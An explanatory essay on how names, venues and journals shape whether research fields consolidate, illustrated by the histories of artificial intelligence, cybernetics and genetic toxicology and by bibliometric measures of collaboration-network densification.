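# How naming, venues and journals shape whether a research field consolidates

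## What it means for a research field to consolidate

A research field is a community of researchers that judges its own members' work and has a lasting place in universities or other institutions. Physics and economics are fields, and so are much smaller specialties such as the study of prions, the misfolded proteins that cause mad cow disease. Most fields begin as a few people in different departments who work on related problems under different names and publish wherever they can. Consolidation is the process by which such an area acquires a shared name, shared institutions and recognised boundaries. Some areas acquire all of these, while others split, are absorbed by older disciplines, or keep a name whose users share little else. AI safety, research that aims to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, still has competing names and young institutions, which is one reason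 to look at how older areas fared.

In the classic definition, the sociologist Richard Whitley called fields "reputational work organizations". Firms control their employees' work through managers and wages, whereas researchers in a field work for a reputation among their colleagues, whose opinion settles what journals print, whom departments hire and therefore which problems a sensible person takes up. On this view, a popular topic may not be a field, however many papers researchers publish on it. An economist who writes about climate policy and owes her tenure to other economists is still working in economics. A rough test of which field a young researcher belongs to is therefore whose good opinion they need.

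A research field consolidates socially when it gains shared institutions, such as societies, conferences, journals, posts and degrees, and intellectually when its members share questions, methods, theories and standards of evidence. A field can be strong in one respect and weak in the other. Bettencourt and Kaiser (2015) note in *Formation of Scientific Fields as a Universal Topological Transition* that the physicists who study cosmic strings (hypothetical thread-like relics of the early universe) number only a few thousand and use the same concepts and techniques. Universities don't need separate departments for the subject. Nanotechnology has hundreds of thousands of authors, but their topics and methods are far more varied and less closely connected. The same distinction separates multidisciplinary work, in which several disciplines operate side by side and need share only a building or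 conference, from interdisciplinary work, which integrates them through common concepts and methods.

### What a name, a venue and a boundary do

A name makes work easier to find, which matters most when a field is new and its work is hardest to find. Bettencourt and Kaiser (2008) observe in *The dynamics of scientific discovery* that the jargon of a new area has usually not settled and often borrows older terms, so searching for its very first papers without knowing what came later is "probably impossible". Students and funders face the same difficulty. A broad name attracts more of them, but it may become an umbrella term for several kinds of work with different aims, and searches for it then return a lot of unwanted work.

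A venue is any place where people present, review or publish work, such as a conference, workshop, journal or online forum. Conferences gather people who would otherwise not meet, and experiments have tested how much collaboration these meetings cause. *Mapping the changing structure of science through diachronic periodical embeddings* (Lyu and Ke, 2025) describes publishing in a particular journal as a way to signal membership of a community and establish a standing within it. A hiring committee with no specialist in the subject cannot judge a paper's argument, so it relies on the journal's name. Journals can certify work by publishing it, but they can also refuse it. Control by editors, reviewers or senior researchers over what is published or funded is called gatekeeping.

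A field's boundaries spare readers from work that members consider worthless, but they can equally shut out a rival with a good argument. Members can find it difficult to tell which has happened.

### How areas win admission

The management scholars Donald Hambrick and Ming-Jer Chen proposed in 2008 that a new academic field behaves like a social movement seeking admission to the university. Their model, drawn from strategic management (the study of how firms compete), has three parts. Differentiation is the claim that existing fields cannot handle some important problem. Mobilisation is the gathering of people and resources, such as meetings, journals, money and posts. Legitimacy is acceptance by the established academy, which newcomers earn partly by argument and partly by adopting the methods and manners that neighbouring fields respect. Differentiation and legitimacy conflict because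 newcomers have to differ enough from older fields to justify a separate existence, yet resemble them enough to be let in. The model describes how a group gains admission, but doesn't test whether that group is a field. A group could win chairs and a journal while its members still depended on the judgement of their home disciplines, and by Whitley's definition it would not yet be a field.

Fields have to differentiate themselves, and much of this happens through what Gieryn (1983), in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, called boundary work, which is what people do and say to decide which work and which people count. Gieryn treated separating science from everything else as a practical job that scientists do, with careers and money at stake, whereas philosophers had long looked for an essential property that sets science apart. In early nineteenth-century Edinburgh,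 anatomists attacked phrenology, the reading of character from the shape of the skull, because its measurements had no fixed scale and because its champion George Combe invited ordinary people to check it for themselves, when the anatomists held that only trained experts could judge. Combe failed to get a university chair, the use of certain lecture halls and a section of the British Association for the Advancement of Science, though some phrenological ideas passed into physiological psychology without him. Gieryn found that people turn to boundary work when they want to expand into another profession's territory, to monopolise authority by labelling rivals "pseudo" or "amateur", or to protect their autonomy by blaming outsiders. Where they draw the boundary depends on the purpose, so the Victorian physicist John Tyndall stressed science's hard facts when he argued against clergymen and its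 pure theory when he argued against engineers. Gieryn thought that disciplines and specialties draw their borders with each other in the same way. Explaining the motives behind a boundary doesn't settle whether it was a good one, and the anatomists could still be right about phrenology.

Frickel and Gross (2005), *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements*, offers a more general account of movements than Hambrick and Chen's. The two sociologists define such a movement as a collective effort to pursue a research programme against resistance from other scholars. It is temporary, and it is political in the sense that it would redistribute posts, attention and money. They propose that a movement is more likely to emerge when high-status scholars are dissatisfied with the prevailing ideas. It is more likely to succeed when it has funding, jobs, and places such as laboratories, conferences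 and retreats where members can keep meeting potential recruits, and when members frame their ideas to fit the concerns of the people they hope to win over. In an interview with Muehlhauser (2014), *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements*, Frickel said that new ideas are necessary, but the winners are those whose champions organise support. The theory's main weakness is that it lists conditions for success without explaining much about how each one works. Understanding Society's *Mechanisms and intellectual movements* (2014) makes this criticism and doubts that "general theory" is the right label. The propositions are also hard to falsify, because almost any successful group can be found to have had resources and a message that somebody liked.

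### How to measure consolidation

Academic posts and curricula are the most direct evidence of social consolidation. Researchers can count the universities that grant degrees under the field's name, the job advertisements that ask for that specialty, and the textbooks that cover the same material. But this evidence appears late and records are patchy, so most quantitative work relies on bibliometrics, the statistical study of publications, citations and co-authorship.

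One bibliometric method looks for clusters of journals linked by citations. For every decade since the 1950s, Lyu and Ke followed random chains of citations from paper to paper and recorded each paper's journal. They then treated each chain as a sentence and each journal as a word, and applied a standard language-processing technique that places words close together when they appear in similar contexts. When a group of journals forms a new, tight cluster, a new research area has probably formed. AIDS research and nanotechnology both show up this way in the 1980s. A few papers can distort the results. The biology journal *Proceedings of the Royal Society B* moved towards computer vision in the 1980s because it had published a handful of very influential papers on that subject, then moved back.

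In *Mapping the Evolution of Scientific Fields*, Herrera, Roberts and Gulbahce (2009) came closer to measuring the intellectual side of consolidation. Physicists attach topic codes to their papers, and the study linked two codes if they appeared together at least 20% more often than chance would predict. Dense clusters of codes matched known fields, and from 1985 to 2006 the longer-lived clusters tended to contain more topics (rank correlation with age 0.59) and more papers (0.38). This method works only where a discipline already maintains a list of codes, which an unconsolidated area lacks.

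The third approach uses co-authorship. Draw a point for each author and a line between any two who have published together. The resulting network can show homophily, the share of links that join members of the same group, and a high value may mean that one name covers two camps. It can also show whether a scattering of small teams has turned into a connected community, a change that *Scale-free identity* (2024), a study of social network research, compares to a gas condensing into something cohesive. Bettencourt, Kaiser and Kaur (2009), in *Scientific discovery and topological transitions in collaboration networks*, measured the change in eight areas. They found that the links follow a simple law,

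E = A × N^α

where N is the number of authors, E the number of links between them, and A and α are constants for each area. If α is 1, links grow in step with authors and the average author has as many collaborators as before. If α is above 1, the network "densifies". Each link gives a collaborator to two people, so the average number of collaborators is 2E/N, which grows as N to the power α − 1.

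In an area with 1,000 authors and 2,000 links, the average author has four collaborators. If α = 1.2, doubling the area to 2,000 authors multiplies the number of links by 2^1.2, or about 2.3, to roughly 4,600. The average number of collaborators grows by a factor of 2^0.2, or about 1.15, to 4.6. At 10,000 authors, the average would be 6.3.

Bettencourt and Kaiser's December 2008 project report, which preceded the journal article, lists a value for each area. The last column below is derived from the law.

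| Area | Authors | α | Change in collaborators per author when the area doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmological inflation | 3,410 | 1.38 | +30% |
| String theory | 25,022 | 1.36 | +28% |
| Cosmic strings | 2,292 | 1.21 | +16% |
| Quantum computing | 7,518 | 1.21 | +16% |
| Carbon nanotubes | 25,464 | 1.17 | +13% |
| Scrapie and prions | 14,620 | 1.12 | +9% |
| H5N1 bird flu | 1,281 | 1.05 | +4% |
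| Cold fusion | 1,637 | 0.99 | −1% |

Cold fusion, the claim that nuclear fusion can occur near room temperature, attracted 871 publications, but its collaboration network never densified. In the other areas that Bettencourt and Kaiser examined in their 2015 paper, most authors eventually joined a single connected cluster, called a "giant component". This cluster appeared at 114 authors for cosmological inflation, 1,460 for nanotechnology (densification exponent α = 1.36) and 6,285 for sustainability science (α = 1.27), so the number of authors alone is a poor guide to whether a field has consolidated.

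Bettencourt and Kaiser interpret the pattern to mean that shared concepts make collaboration possible. Quantum computing supports this: the area grew a little before 1994–95 without densifying, then densified once it had a common framework. But α can rise for other reasons. A paper with ten authors creates 45 links, so an area whose teams merely get bigger will densify even if the teams never work with each other. Links are also never removed, so they remain in the network after a collaboration ends. Bettencourt and Kaiser suggest that the movement of postdoctoral researchers between universities may explain much of the pattern, including the lower values in biomedicine, where each appointment lasts about a third longer than in physics. They also point out that whole archives of papers and patents go through similar transitions without being single fields. They conclude that densification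 is probably necessary for a successful field and possibly not sufficient. Because the sample includes only one clear failure, the claim that densification is necessary is also a guess.

### Why a handful of histories cannot prove causes

The main evidence on what names, venues and boundaries do comes from six histories, all of areas that succeeded or partly succeeded. Areas that disappear are harder to study because they leave no society archive, no anniversary volume and perhaps no agreed term to search for in a database. Bettencourt and Kaiser remark that most new research directions are "red herrings", and hardly anyone writes the history of those.

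Studying only the fields that consolidated can lead to seriously wrong conclusions about what helped them. Suppose ninety of a hundred new research areas start a journal. Nine of those ninety become fields, as does one of the ten without a journal. The success rate is one in ten either way, so the journals made no difference. But a historian who studies only the ten successes will see that nine had a journal, and may well conclude that a new field should start one.

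Ackermann (2006), in *Indicators of Failed Information Epidemics in the Scientific Journal Literature*, examined two failures, cold fusion and polywater (a supposed new form of water that turned out not to exist). The signs of failure that Ackermann took from earlier literature include a rapid rise and fall in the number of authors, work across several disciplines and more papers with multiple authors. Until the number of authors falls, a promising young field could show the same signs. Both cases were also famous, but most failures probably attract less attention, because two or three people retire and nobody continues their work.

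Names and journals often follow a field's growth, which makes it hard to tell whether they contributed to it. According to Lyu and Ke, publishers created several AIDS journals in the 1980s because researchers already had more work on the new disease than existing outlets could accommodate. The journals may have helped afterwards, but they did not start the field. A large grant programme can also produce a conference and growth at the same time, by paying for both the conference and the people who would have expanded the area without the conference.

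Samples so far are small, and larger ones would help. *Network assembly of scientific communities of varying size and specificity* (2018) notes that the main co-authorship studies covered only a small group of fields. Frickel, whose own theory rests on case studies, told Muehlhauser that the method "does not produce generalizable knowledge" and asked for explicit comparisons across disciplines and countries. A single history can still rule out a cause by establishing the order of events, since a journal founded after a field grew cannot have caused that growth. It can also refute a claim that something is necessary. For example, one field that lasted for decades without a common theory shows that a field can last without one.

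## Artificial intelligence and cybernetics: two names for overlapping work

In the early 1950s, researchers who compared brains with machines used several names for their work. The best known was cybernetics, which the mathematician Norbert Wiener introduced in a 1948 book as the study of control and communication "in the animal and the machine". Its central idea was feedback. A thermostat measures a room's temperature and turns the heating on or off to correct it, and cyberneticians thought animals pursue goals in much the same way, by measuring how far off they are and adjusting. They hoped that one theory would cover nerves, anti-aircraft guns and whole societies.

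"Automata studies" was narrower and more mathematical. An automaton here is an abstract machine that moves from one state to another by fixed rules, and researchers asked what such machines could compute. The work extended to brains because the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts had argued in 1943 that neurons work as on-off switches, so a network of them can carry out logical operations. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who met at the RAND Corporation, a research institute for the US Air Force, called their own work "complex information processing". With the programmer Clifford Shaw, they wrote the Logic Theorist, a program that proved theorems by searching a tree of possible deductions, using rules of thumb to skip unpromising branches.

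Research under the two names overlapped heavily. Artificial neural networks, simplified models of connected nerve cells, were already part of cybernetics when the automata theorists took them up. John von Neumann, whose 1945 report set out the basic design of the modern computer, called its logical components "neurons" and attended the main cybernetics meetings.

### How McCarthy chose the name

John McCarthy was a young mathematician at Dartmouth College when he used the phrase "artificial intelligence" in a 1955 grant proposal for a summer research project. In *The Dartmouth Conference* (1987), he traced the choice to a book he had been editing with Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. Shannon wanted a modest title, which ruled out any suggestion of machine intelligence, and the book became *Automata Studies*. McCarthy found many of the submitted papers "pedestrian", so for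 the summer project he wanted "to nail the flag to the mast". Shannon still signed the proposal, along with Marvin Minsky and IBM's Nathaniel Rochester.

McCarthy gave another reason for the name in his review of *The Question of Artificial Intelligence*, a collection of essays by philosophers and sociologists. He had wanted "to escape association with" cybernetics because he thought its concentration on analogue feedback was misguided, and because he didn't want to have to either accept Wiener as a guru or argue with him. This is an example of what Gieryn called boundary work, although the new field did not yet have any members to protect.

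The two reasons are compatible, but both come from McCarthy alone, some three decades after the event, and he warned that he had consulted no documents and that the job needed a historian. He recalled asking the Rockefeller Foundation for $15,000 and getting $7,500, which is close to the $13,500 and $7,500 given by the Rockefeller Archive Center, which holds the grant files. The foundation's Robert Morison wrote to him on 30 November 1955 that the new field was "difficult to grasp very clearly" and offered five weeks' support instead of two months'. McCarthy remembered getting the money in December, when most of the people he wanted had already made plans for the summer.

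The claim that the name "artificial intelligence" was chosen to get away from cybernetics is hard to check because it rests on John McCarthy's word. Benjamin Peters, reviewing Ronald Kline's *The Cybernetics Moment* (2015), also gave this reason "according to John McCarthy". Kline, a historian of technology, had used unpublished archives for a 2011 article on the Dartmouth conference. He found that the relationships between cybernetics, automata studies and AI in the 1950s were complex, which is a reason not to treat the new name as a clean break. Thomas Haigh's *Conjoined Twins* (2023), the first of a series of columns on AI's history in *Communications of the ACM*, offers a less personal explanation. Haigh calls AI a brand that researchers at a few elite institutions used to tie their work to lofty goals and win support. He also points out that the name narrowed the subject. Some enthusiasts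 in the 1940s had held that every computer was already a thinking machine, but AI researchers reserved the word "thinking" for tasks that were hard to program, such as learning or using language.

The summer project did little to unite researchers. Some invitees never came, most of the others made short visits that didn't always overlap, and McCarthy wrote that there was "no real joint work". People already working on intelligent machines carried on as before, and the project didn't lead others to start. The Rockefeller Archive Center credits the meeting with bringing separate specialists together, but McCarthy's account is more believable because he organised the project and had reason to flatter it.

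McCarthy credited the Dartmouth project with naming the subject. When he and Minsky proposed an AI laboratory at MIT in 1958, the official they approached was enthusiastic and did not respond with "a blank stare". But by then Newell and Simon had a theorem-proving program, and Arthur Samuel of IBM had one that learned to play draughts, so the results may have impressed MIT more than the name did. Neither the name nor the results kept IBM from turning against AI in 1959.

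McCarthy also remarked that the organisations that resisted the name longest contributed little to the subject. Newell and Simon do not fit this claim well. They kept the name "complex information processing" for some years, during which they did much of the best work in the area and founded one of its three leading centres, at what is now Carnegie Mellon University.

### Laboratories, societies and a late cluster of journals

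The other two centres were McCarthy and Minsky's laboratory at MIT and the one McCarthy set up after moving to Stanford in 1962. Most of their money came from the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), a new branch of the US Defense Department that funded well-connected groups without formal competitive review. McCarthy thought AI would have grown much more slowly if its founders had needed to persuade physicists, biologists and psychologists on the usual advisory committees. In Hambrick and Chen's terms, AI mobilised resources before it had won legitimacy from neighbouring fields, because ARPA's funding made their approval unnecessary.

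AI gained legitimacy from computer science, which was itself new and had few prestigious subjects. Carnegie and Stanford both set up computer science departments in 1965, and four of the first eleven winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, were Minsky, McCarthy, Newell and Simon. People who thought AI mattered could now decide whether an AI researcher got a doctorate, a post or a promotion.

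Dedicated venues for AI followed. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main society for computer scientists, gained a special interest group on AI, SIGART, in 1966. The International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) first met in 1969, and the journal *Artificial Intelligence* began in 1970. In 1979 American researchers founded the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). SIGART's chair, Lee Erman, explained the move by saying that a special interest group had to ask the ACM's permission for its budgets, publications and conferences, and that a national scientific organisation needed more independence.

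The founders and their institutions kept a firm hold on AI's main conference and its textbooks. IJCAI had nearly 1,000 registrants in 1977, yet six of its nine invited papers came from Simon, Minsky, McCarthy, or people whom Simon and his students had trained. Haigh found seven AI textbooks published between 1971 and 1977, and all eight of their authors held degrees from MIT or Stanford.

All of this is social consolidation. To study intellectual consolidation, Van den Besselaar and Leydesdorff (1996), in *Mapping change in scientific specialties*, started from the journal *Artificial Intelligence* and used factor analysis to group journals with similar citation patterns in each year from 1982 to 1992. If AI were a settled specialty, the same journals should appear beside *Artificial Intelligence* every year. Until 1988, 33 years after McCarthy's proposal, it was the only journal the groups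 shared from one period to the next. After that, a core of three or four journals remained stable. Leydesdorff, Bornmann and colleagues (2013), in *Referenced Publication Years Spectroscopy applied to iMetrics*, name the core journals as *Artificial Intelligence*, *AI Magazine* and *IEEE Expert*.

The gap is probably shorter than it looks. *AI Magazine* began in 1980 and *IEEE Expert* in 1986, so this trio of journals could not have formed much earlier. AI researchers also published much of their work in conference proceedings, so a study of journals would miss a community that mostly met and argued at IJCAI. Van den Besselaar and Leydesdorff acknowledge that the choice of starting journal matters too, and their data can't show whether the 1970s were more or less orderly.

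The date does get some support from teaching. The ACM's first model curriculum, in 1968, included one AI course, an advanced elective that it described as "essentially descriptive" and suitable for teaching as a survey of cases. In 1988 an ACM task force listed AI and robotics among the nine core areas of computer science. AI therefore had a laboratory, a conference and a society well before other computer scientists thought every student should learn it.

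### Why cybernetics dispersed

Cybernetics started earlier than AI and had a much more famous name in the 1950s. Between 1946 and 1953 the Josiah Macy Jr. Foundation paid for ten conferences in New York. Participants included Wiener, von Neumann, McCulloch and the anthropologists Margaret Mead and Gregory Bateson. The conferences began under the title "feedback mechanisms" and took the name cybernetics after Wiener's book appeared. According to the American Society for Cybernetics, the foundation's Frank Fremont-Smith opened each conference by reminding participants that they needed a new shared language. But looking back in 1968, Mead said that "the whole thing fragmented."

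The most detailed explanation comes from Stuart Umpleby, a management scholar who took his doctorate among cyberneticians and later became president of their American society. In *A Brief History of Cybernetics in the United States* (2008), he suspects that the movement "never came together". Its members kept their posts in their home disciplines, and the few degree programmes they started usually closed when a founder retired or died. The leading American centre, the Biological Computer Laboratory at the University of Illinois, opened in 1958 and did not outlast the retirement of its founder, Heinz von Foerster, in 1976. By Whitley's test, most cyberneticians needed the good opinion of engineers, psychologists or anthropologists more than that of other cyberneticians.

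Both areas suffered in the early 1970s when Congress, worried about military influence on universities during the Vietnam War, stopped the Defense Department from funding research without a direct military purpose. The Illinois laboratory lost its support, and ARPA's generous grants to the AI laboratories ended. Yet Haigh (2023), in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, shows that SIGART grew from 1,241 members in 1973 to 3,500 by mid-1978, while the American Society for Cybernetics held no meetings in the late 1970s. AI was based in computer science departments, which were expanding quickly (American universities awarded 2,388 bachelor's degrees in the subject in 1970–71 and 15,121 ten years later). Cybernetics had no department to rely on. This compares only two areas, and AI had more money to begin with, but it suggests that students and posts protected AI better than a name could have.

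Cybernetics had only a weak society to hold it together. The American Society for Cybernetics was founded in 1964, eleven years after the last Macy conference, and Umpleby says its founders were responding mainly to the Cold War. The Soviet government was funding cybernetics generously, some American officials feared a "cybernetics gap", and a Washington lunch club whose members came from the CIA, the Atomic Energy Commission and computer companies set up the society. The British Society for Literature and Science's review of *The Cybernetics Moment* refers to covert CIA patronage. Membership usually stayed below 400. After a quarrel among the officers, a rival association existed for a few years, and in the early 1970s the society lost control of its *Journal of Cybernetics* when a dispute with the publisher went to arbitration. The journal continued, publishing mostly engineering while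 the society's members were turning to biology and the social sciences.

In 1987 the society's members finally agreed on a programme, deciding to concentrate on "second-order cybernetics", which studies the observer as part of the system observed. Umpleby reports that membership then fell to about 100, although the approach attracted strong interest in Europe. Consolidating around one programme can evidently shrink a community to the few who share it.

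Historians also blame the breadth of cybernetics. According to the summary of Kline's book in *A Coming of (Information) Age Story* (Issues in Science and Technology), cybernetics suffered from being too many things at once, including a field of study, a worldview, a buzzword and a theory of automation. Umpleby likewise says that its researchers never agreed on fundamentals. He cites Eric Dent's argument that the systems sciences departed from classical science along eight dimensions, such as circular causation, self-organisation and the role of the observer. Each subfield stressed a different combination, which led to different questions and then different methods. This explanation is plausible, but AI also lacked an agreed theory of intelligence, and it survived.

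Cybernetic ideas continued in other fields. Umpleby counts four main successors: computer science and AI, control engineering, second-order cybernetics, and work on social systems and family therapy. Cognitive science drew on the same period. McCarthy would have disputed the first successor, since he insisted that his approach, like those of Minsky, Newell and Simon, was quite different from those of Wiener, von Neumann and McCulloch. The split was also slower than either account implies. Umpleby dates it to the Dartmouth meeting of 1956, but a citation analysis reported by Haigh shows that neural-network research, the part of AI closest to cybernetics, was more prominent than symbolic AI into the early 1960s.

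Dispersal harmed research as well as careers. Umpleby says that without programmes to teach the older work, people keep reinventing it. He gives the example of the complex-systems researchers around the Santa Fe Institute in New Mexico, who rarely refer to cybernetics.

### Researchers who worked under other names

The name "artificial intelligence" went out of favour in the 1990s. In the 1980s, companies and government money had rushed into expert systems, programs that apply hundreds of rules taken from interviews with human specialists. In 1984 Drew McDermott, an AI researcher at Yale, described to an AAAI panel what might happen if the promises failed. Funding would vanish, and "Everybody hurriedly changes the names of their research projects to something else." Haigh (2024) writes in *How the AI Boom Went Bust* that much of this had happened by the end of the decade. The frequency of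 "artificial intelligence" in printed English fell to less than a third of its peak by 2010. No AI researcher won a Turing Award between 1995 and 2010.

The word counts show that writers used the term "artificial intelligence" less. They can't show how many researchers dropped it to protect their grants, and they may make the decline in research look larger than it was. AI kept its place in the curriculum, and in South Korea its funding and publications rose through the late 1980s and early 1990s.

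Machine learning, the study of programs that improve from data, established three of its venues while AI was booming. A 1980 workshop at Carnegie Mellon grew into the International Conference on Machine Learning, the journal *Machine Learning* began in 1986, and the conference now called NeurIPS, which welcomed neural-network research, first met in 1987. These dates don't quite fit the common account of machine learning as the main example of a field that hid from the AI label, because the later funding cuts cannot have caused any of the three. Haigh argues that neural-network researchers worked under the names "machine learning" or "pattern recognition" because AI's leaders had already defined the subject around symbolic methods, in which a program manipulates coded symbols by logical rules. The later bust in AI probably gave them less reason to return to the AI label.

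Machine learning researchers soon showed how much they could do without a publisher. Kluwer, a commercial company, owned the journal *Machine Learning* and charged for access. In 2000 the computer scientist Leslie Kaelbling started the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, which put its papers online for free and let authors keep their copyright. In October 2001 forty members of the older journal's editorial board resigned in a public letter, saying that journals should serve researchers by giving everyone access at a price they could afford. The new journal quickly became one of the most respected in the field, though *Machine Learning* also survived.

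The cyberneticians had also fallen out with a publisher, but they ended up with nothing. The machine-learning editors fared better partly because, by 2001, a few volunteers could distribute a journal on the web for almost no money. They also took with them the reputations that had made authors want to publish in the old journal, whereas the American Society for Cybernetics had few members and was drifting away from the engineers who filled its journal. Neither dispute was about the quality of the papers, and the machine-learning editors did not object to the field's name or boundaries.

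Work on the old problems of artificial intelligence changed while few people were using the label. *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now* (Haigh, 2025) describes a shift to probabilistic methods and large data sets during the 1990s and early 2000s. In the 2010s, deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, began to recognise images and speech far better than earlier programs, and "artificial intelligence" returned as the common name. Companies and public institutions adopted it readily, although many machine-learning theorists had not thought of themselves as working on AI. The name now refers mainly to neural networks, which it once excluded.

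### What the name did for the quality of research

The ambitious name "artificial intelligence" probably helped researchers raise money, which paid for good work, though often not the work the name implied. AI researchers needed the largest computers available and better ways to use them. McCarthy designed the programming language Lisp, invented automatic garbage collection (the recovery of memory that a program no longer needs) and promoted time-sharing, which let many people use one machine at once. Haigh considers contributions of this kind more important to computing than AI's early attempts to reproduce thought. Researchers with the same grants might have made these contributions under a less ambitious name.

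The name "artificial intelligence" also encouraged people to read a lot into narrow results. Simon predicted in 1960 that within 25 years machines would be able to do any job in an organisation. The most celebrated demonstration of the early 1970s was Terry Winograd's SHRDLU, which answered questions in English about a simulated table of coloured blocks. Textbooks reprinted a conversation with the program for decades, but Winograd later said that he had scripted it carefully and that the program was never robust even within its tiny world. The British mathematician James Lighthill attacked the whole approach in a 1973 report for the UK's Science Research Council. The historian Jon Agar, whose analysis Haigh cites, argues that AI researchers were vulnerable to this attack because they had blurred the line between particular techniques and general intelligence. The name was not the only problem,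 since other parts of computing also made wild predictions that often came true, whereas AI's early methods didn't scale.

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang, whom Haigh quotes in *Between the Booms* (2024), thinks "artificial intelligence" was a "poor choice of words" and that "applied statistics" would have caused less confusion about whether machines understand anything. But "applied statistics" would have been an odd name in 1956, because Newell and Simon's program used logic and search and no statistics. "Complex information processing" was available and would have caused as little confusion, but it was broad enough to describe a payroll program too.

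The label "artificial intelligence" did not mark out a distinct kind of research very well. In 1968 a team building a robot at the Stanford Research Institute published A*, a method for finding the shortest route. A* counted as AI, but a closely related earlier algorithm by Edsger Dijkstra, who had no connection with the field, did not. Later theorem-proving programs far outperformed Newell and Simon's, but their makers claimed no resemblance to human thought and didn't call their work AI. A student who searched under "AI" would have missed some of the best work on reasoning or planning.

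Excluding neural networks did the most damage. Minsky and Seymour Papert published a book in 1969 on the limits of the perceptron, a simple network that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt had championed, and the subject then almost disappeared from AI teaching. Patrick Winston of MIT, a specialist in machine learning and computer vision, left networks out of the most widely used textbook of the period. Elaine Rich, whose 1983 textbook became its main rival, gave them two sentences and said that attempts to build learning programs from random networks had not met "with any degree of success". That judgement was defensible on the evidence of the time, but students who read only these books would have had no way to notice that the evidence was changing during the 1980s. Van den Besselaar and Leydesdorff found that from 1982 to 1992 neural-network research, which would later take over the name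 AI, was neither part of the newly consolidated field nor among the specialties that AI journals regularly exchanged citations with.

It is difficult to say how much this delayed progress. Researchers outside AI kept working on networks, and they may have benefited from having to satisfy engineers and statisticians, who cared about error rates rather than theories of mind. Deep learning also needed far more data and computing power than anyone had in the 1980s, so a friendlier AI establishment could not have prevented the whole delay.

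## Genetic toxicology: a field founded to deal with a hazard

Genetic toxicology is the study of how chemicals, radiation and viruses damage genes. Unlike artificial intelligence and cybernetics, which grew out of ideas about what machines and minds have in common, it was founded by geneticists who feared in the late 1960s that untested synthetic chemicals were damaging the genes of the whole human population.

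The science behind genetic toxicology was already old when the field was founded. In 1941 Charlotte Auerbach and John Michael Robson of Edinburgh University discovered that mustard gas causes mutations, or lasting changes in genes. For the next quarter of a century, geneticists used such chemicals, called mutagens, mainly to produce mutants in the laboratory and learn how genes work.

Some geneticists had also worried early. In March 1950 Joshua Lederberg, then at the University of Wisconsin, found that formaldehyde, hydrogen peroxide and other common chemicals affected bacteria much as radiation did. He wrote to Hermann Muller, who had won a Nobel Prize for showing that X-rays cause mutations, to suggest that the National Research Council look into it. Muller agreed the next day, but the colleague who would have had to propose the project feared "a wild goose chase". Lederberg (1997) recalled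 in *Some Early Stirrings (1950 ff.) of Concern About Environmental Mutagens* that nothing came of it.

In 1968 the geneticist James Crow made the case to a wider public in "Chemical Risk to Future Generations". Ordinary safety tests look for signs of poisoning, but a chemical that poisons nobody may still cause occasional mutations in egg and sperm cells, which children then inherit. A food preservative that caused one harmful mutation in every 10,000 births would harm 400 children a year in a country with four million annual births. No doctor would notice, and some of the children would pass the damage on. Crow also described a "genetic emergency", in which a supposedly harmless compound proves to be a powerful mutagen after many people have already come into contact with it. He asked for a registry of mutagenic chemicals, better tests, routine screening and the monitoring of human populations.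 His evidence came from bacteria, yeast and fruit flies, and there was almost none from people.

### The society and its laboratory

The field's institutions came mostly from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, which belonged to the US Atomic Energy Commission. Its Biology Division had been studying radiation damage since 1946, and by 1965 it kept about 250,000 mice. Alexander Hollaender, the division's founding director, stepped down in 1966 but stayed on as an adviser, mainly to organise meetings. In September 1968 forty biologists met in Maryland and decided to form a society, which was incorporated in May 1969 as the Environmental Mutagen Society.

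The society had 87 members in June 1969 and 452 a year later. It published a newsletter until 1972, and its first scientific meeting, in 1970, attracted 268 people. It also created the Environmental Mutagen Information Center at Oak Ridge, where a small staff collected papers on chemical mutagens, summarised the data in standard tables and entered them into a computer. Anyone could request a free search. In 1972 the centre received 222 requests, mostly from researchers but some from city governments and high school students. The journal *Mutation Research*, founded in 1964, added three sections between 1973 and 1976 for the new work, and the society later started its own journal. By 1976 there were eight similar societies in Europe and Asia.

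### Was it a movement?

In *Chemical Consequences* (2004), the most detailed history of the field, Scott Frickel argues that a social movement of scientists created it. He wrote the book before he and Gross published their general theory of movements. Participants' accounts instead credit accumulated discoveries, Hollaender's leadership and the occasion provided by environmentalism. Frickel objects that thirty years of discoveries had not produced a community. Researchers organised themselves around the organism they studied, such as the fruit fly or a bacterium, and laboratories seldom compared results. Lederberg raised much the same worry in 1950 without an organisation behind him, and it led nowhere, which supports Frickel's argument.

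Frickel counted conferences, training workshops, new societies and similar events to show how suddenly the field changed. There were fewer than two a year from 1964 to 1968, twelve in 1969 and an average of thirteen a year through 1976. He also counted index entries in *Mutation Research*. Between 1968 and 1972, entries for chemical mutagens rose from 17.5 to 120 per volume, while those for radiation rose only from 22.5 to 28.

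These figures show how fast the change was more clearly than what caused it. Papers on chemical mutagens began to multiply in 1968, the year before the society was founded, so the society can't have started the growth, though it may have sustained it. Funding also contributed, as federal support for basic research fell by 10% in real terms between 1968 and 1971 while Congress was becoming more interested in pollution and health. Oak Ridge's radiation biologists needed a new purpose and found one in environmental chemicals. This work suited their budgets, but their concern about the chemicals could also be sincere.

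In 1970 about 70% of the society's officers and councillors were between 40 and 55, and nearly all had secure posts. They testified to Congress and wrote for newspapers, but Frickel finds that most of their activism took place within ordinary scientific work, such as sitting on committees that reviewed caffeine, mercury and the sweetener cyclamate, or choosing to test preservatives and pesticides where earlier geneticists had chosen whatever chemical taught them most about genes.

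At the same time, the society kept its distance from environmental groups. When one asked for information, Hollaender replied that the society would only supply facts and would not join any "action program". This boundary work had practical motives. The society's tax-exempt status restricted lobbying, and the many federal agencies, foundations and companies that funded it had differing political views. The Japanese society was less successful at keeping politics out. Its representative reported in 1972 that left-wing parties had hampered the society's development by using environmental problems against the government.

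The society was deliberately open to people from other disciplines. Dues were ten dollars a year, and members didn't need a degree in genetics. By December 1969 the 276 members came from 31 kinds of department, from entomology to paediatrics, and 44 of them worked in industrial laboratories. Chemical and drug companies paid roughly $6,000 towards the second conference. Some academics complained about this, but Hollaender believed that companies would resist regulation less if they had taken part from the beginning. The companies had their own reasons to take part, because tests for mutations were far cheaper than tests for cancer and could expose a dangerous product before they had spent much on it.

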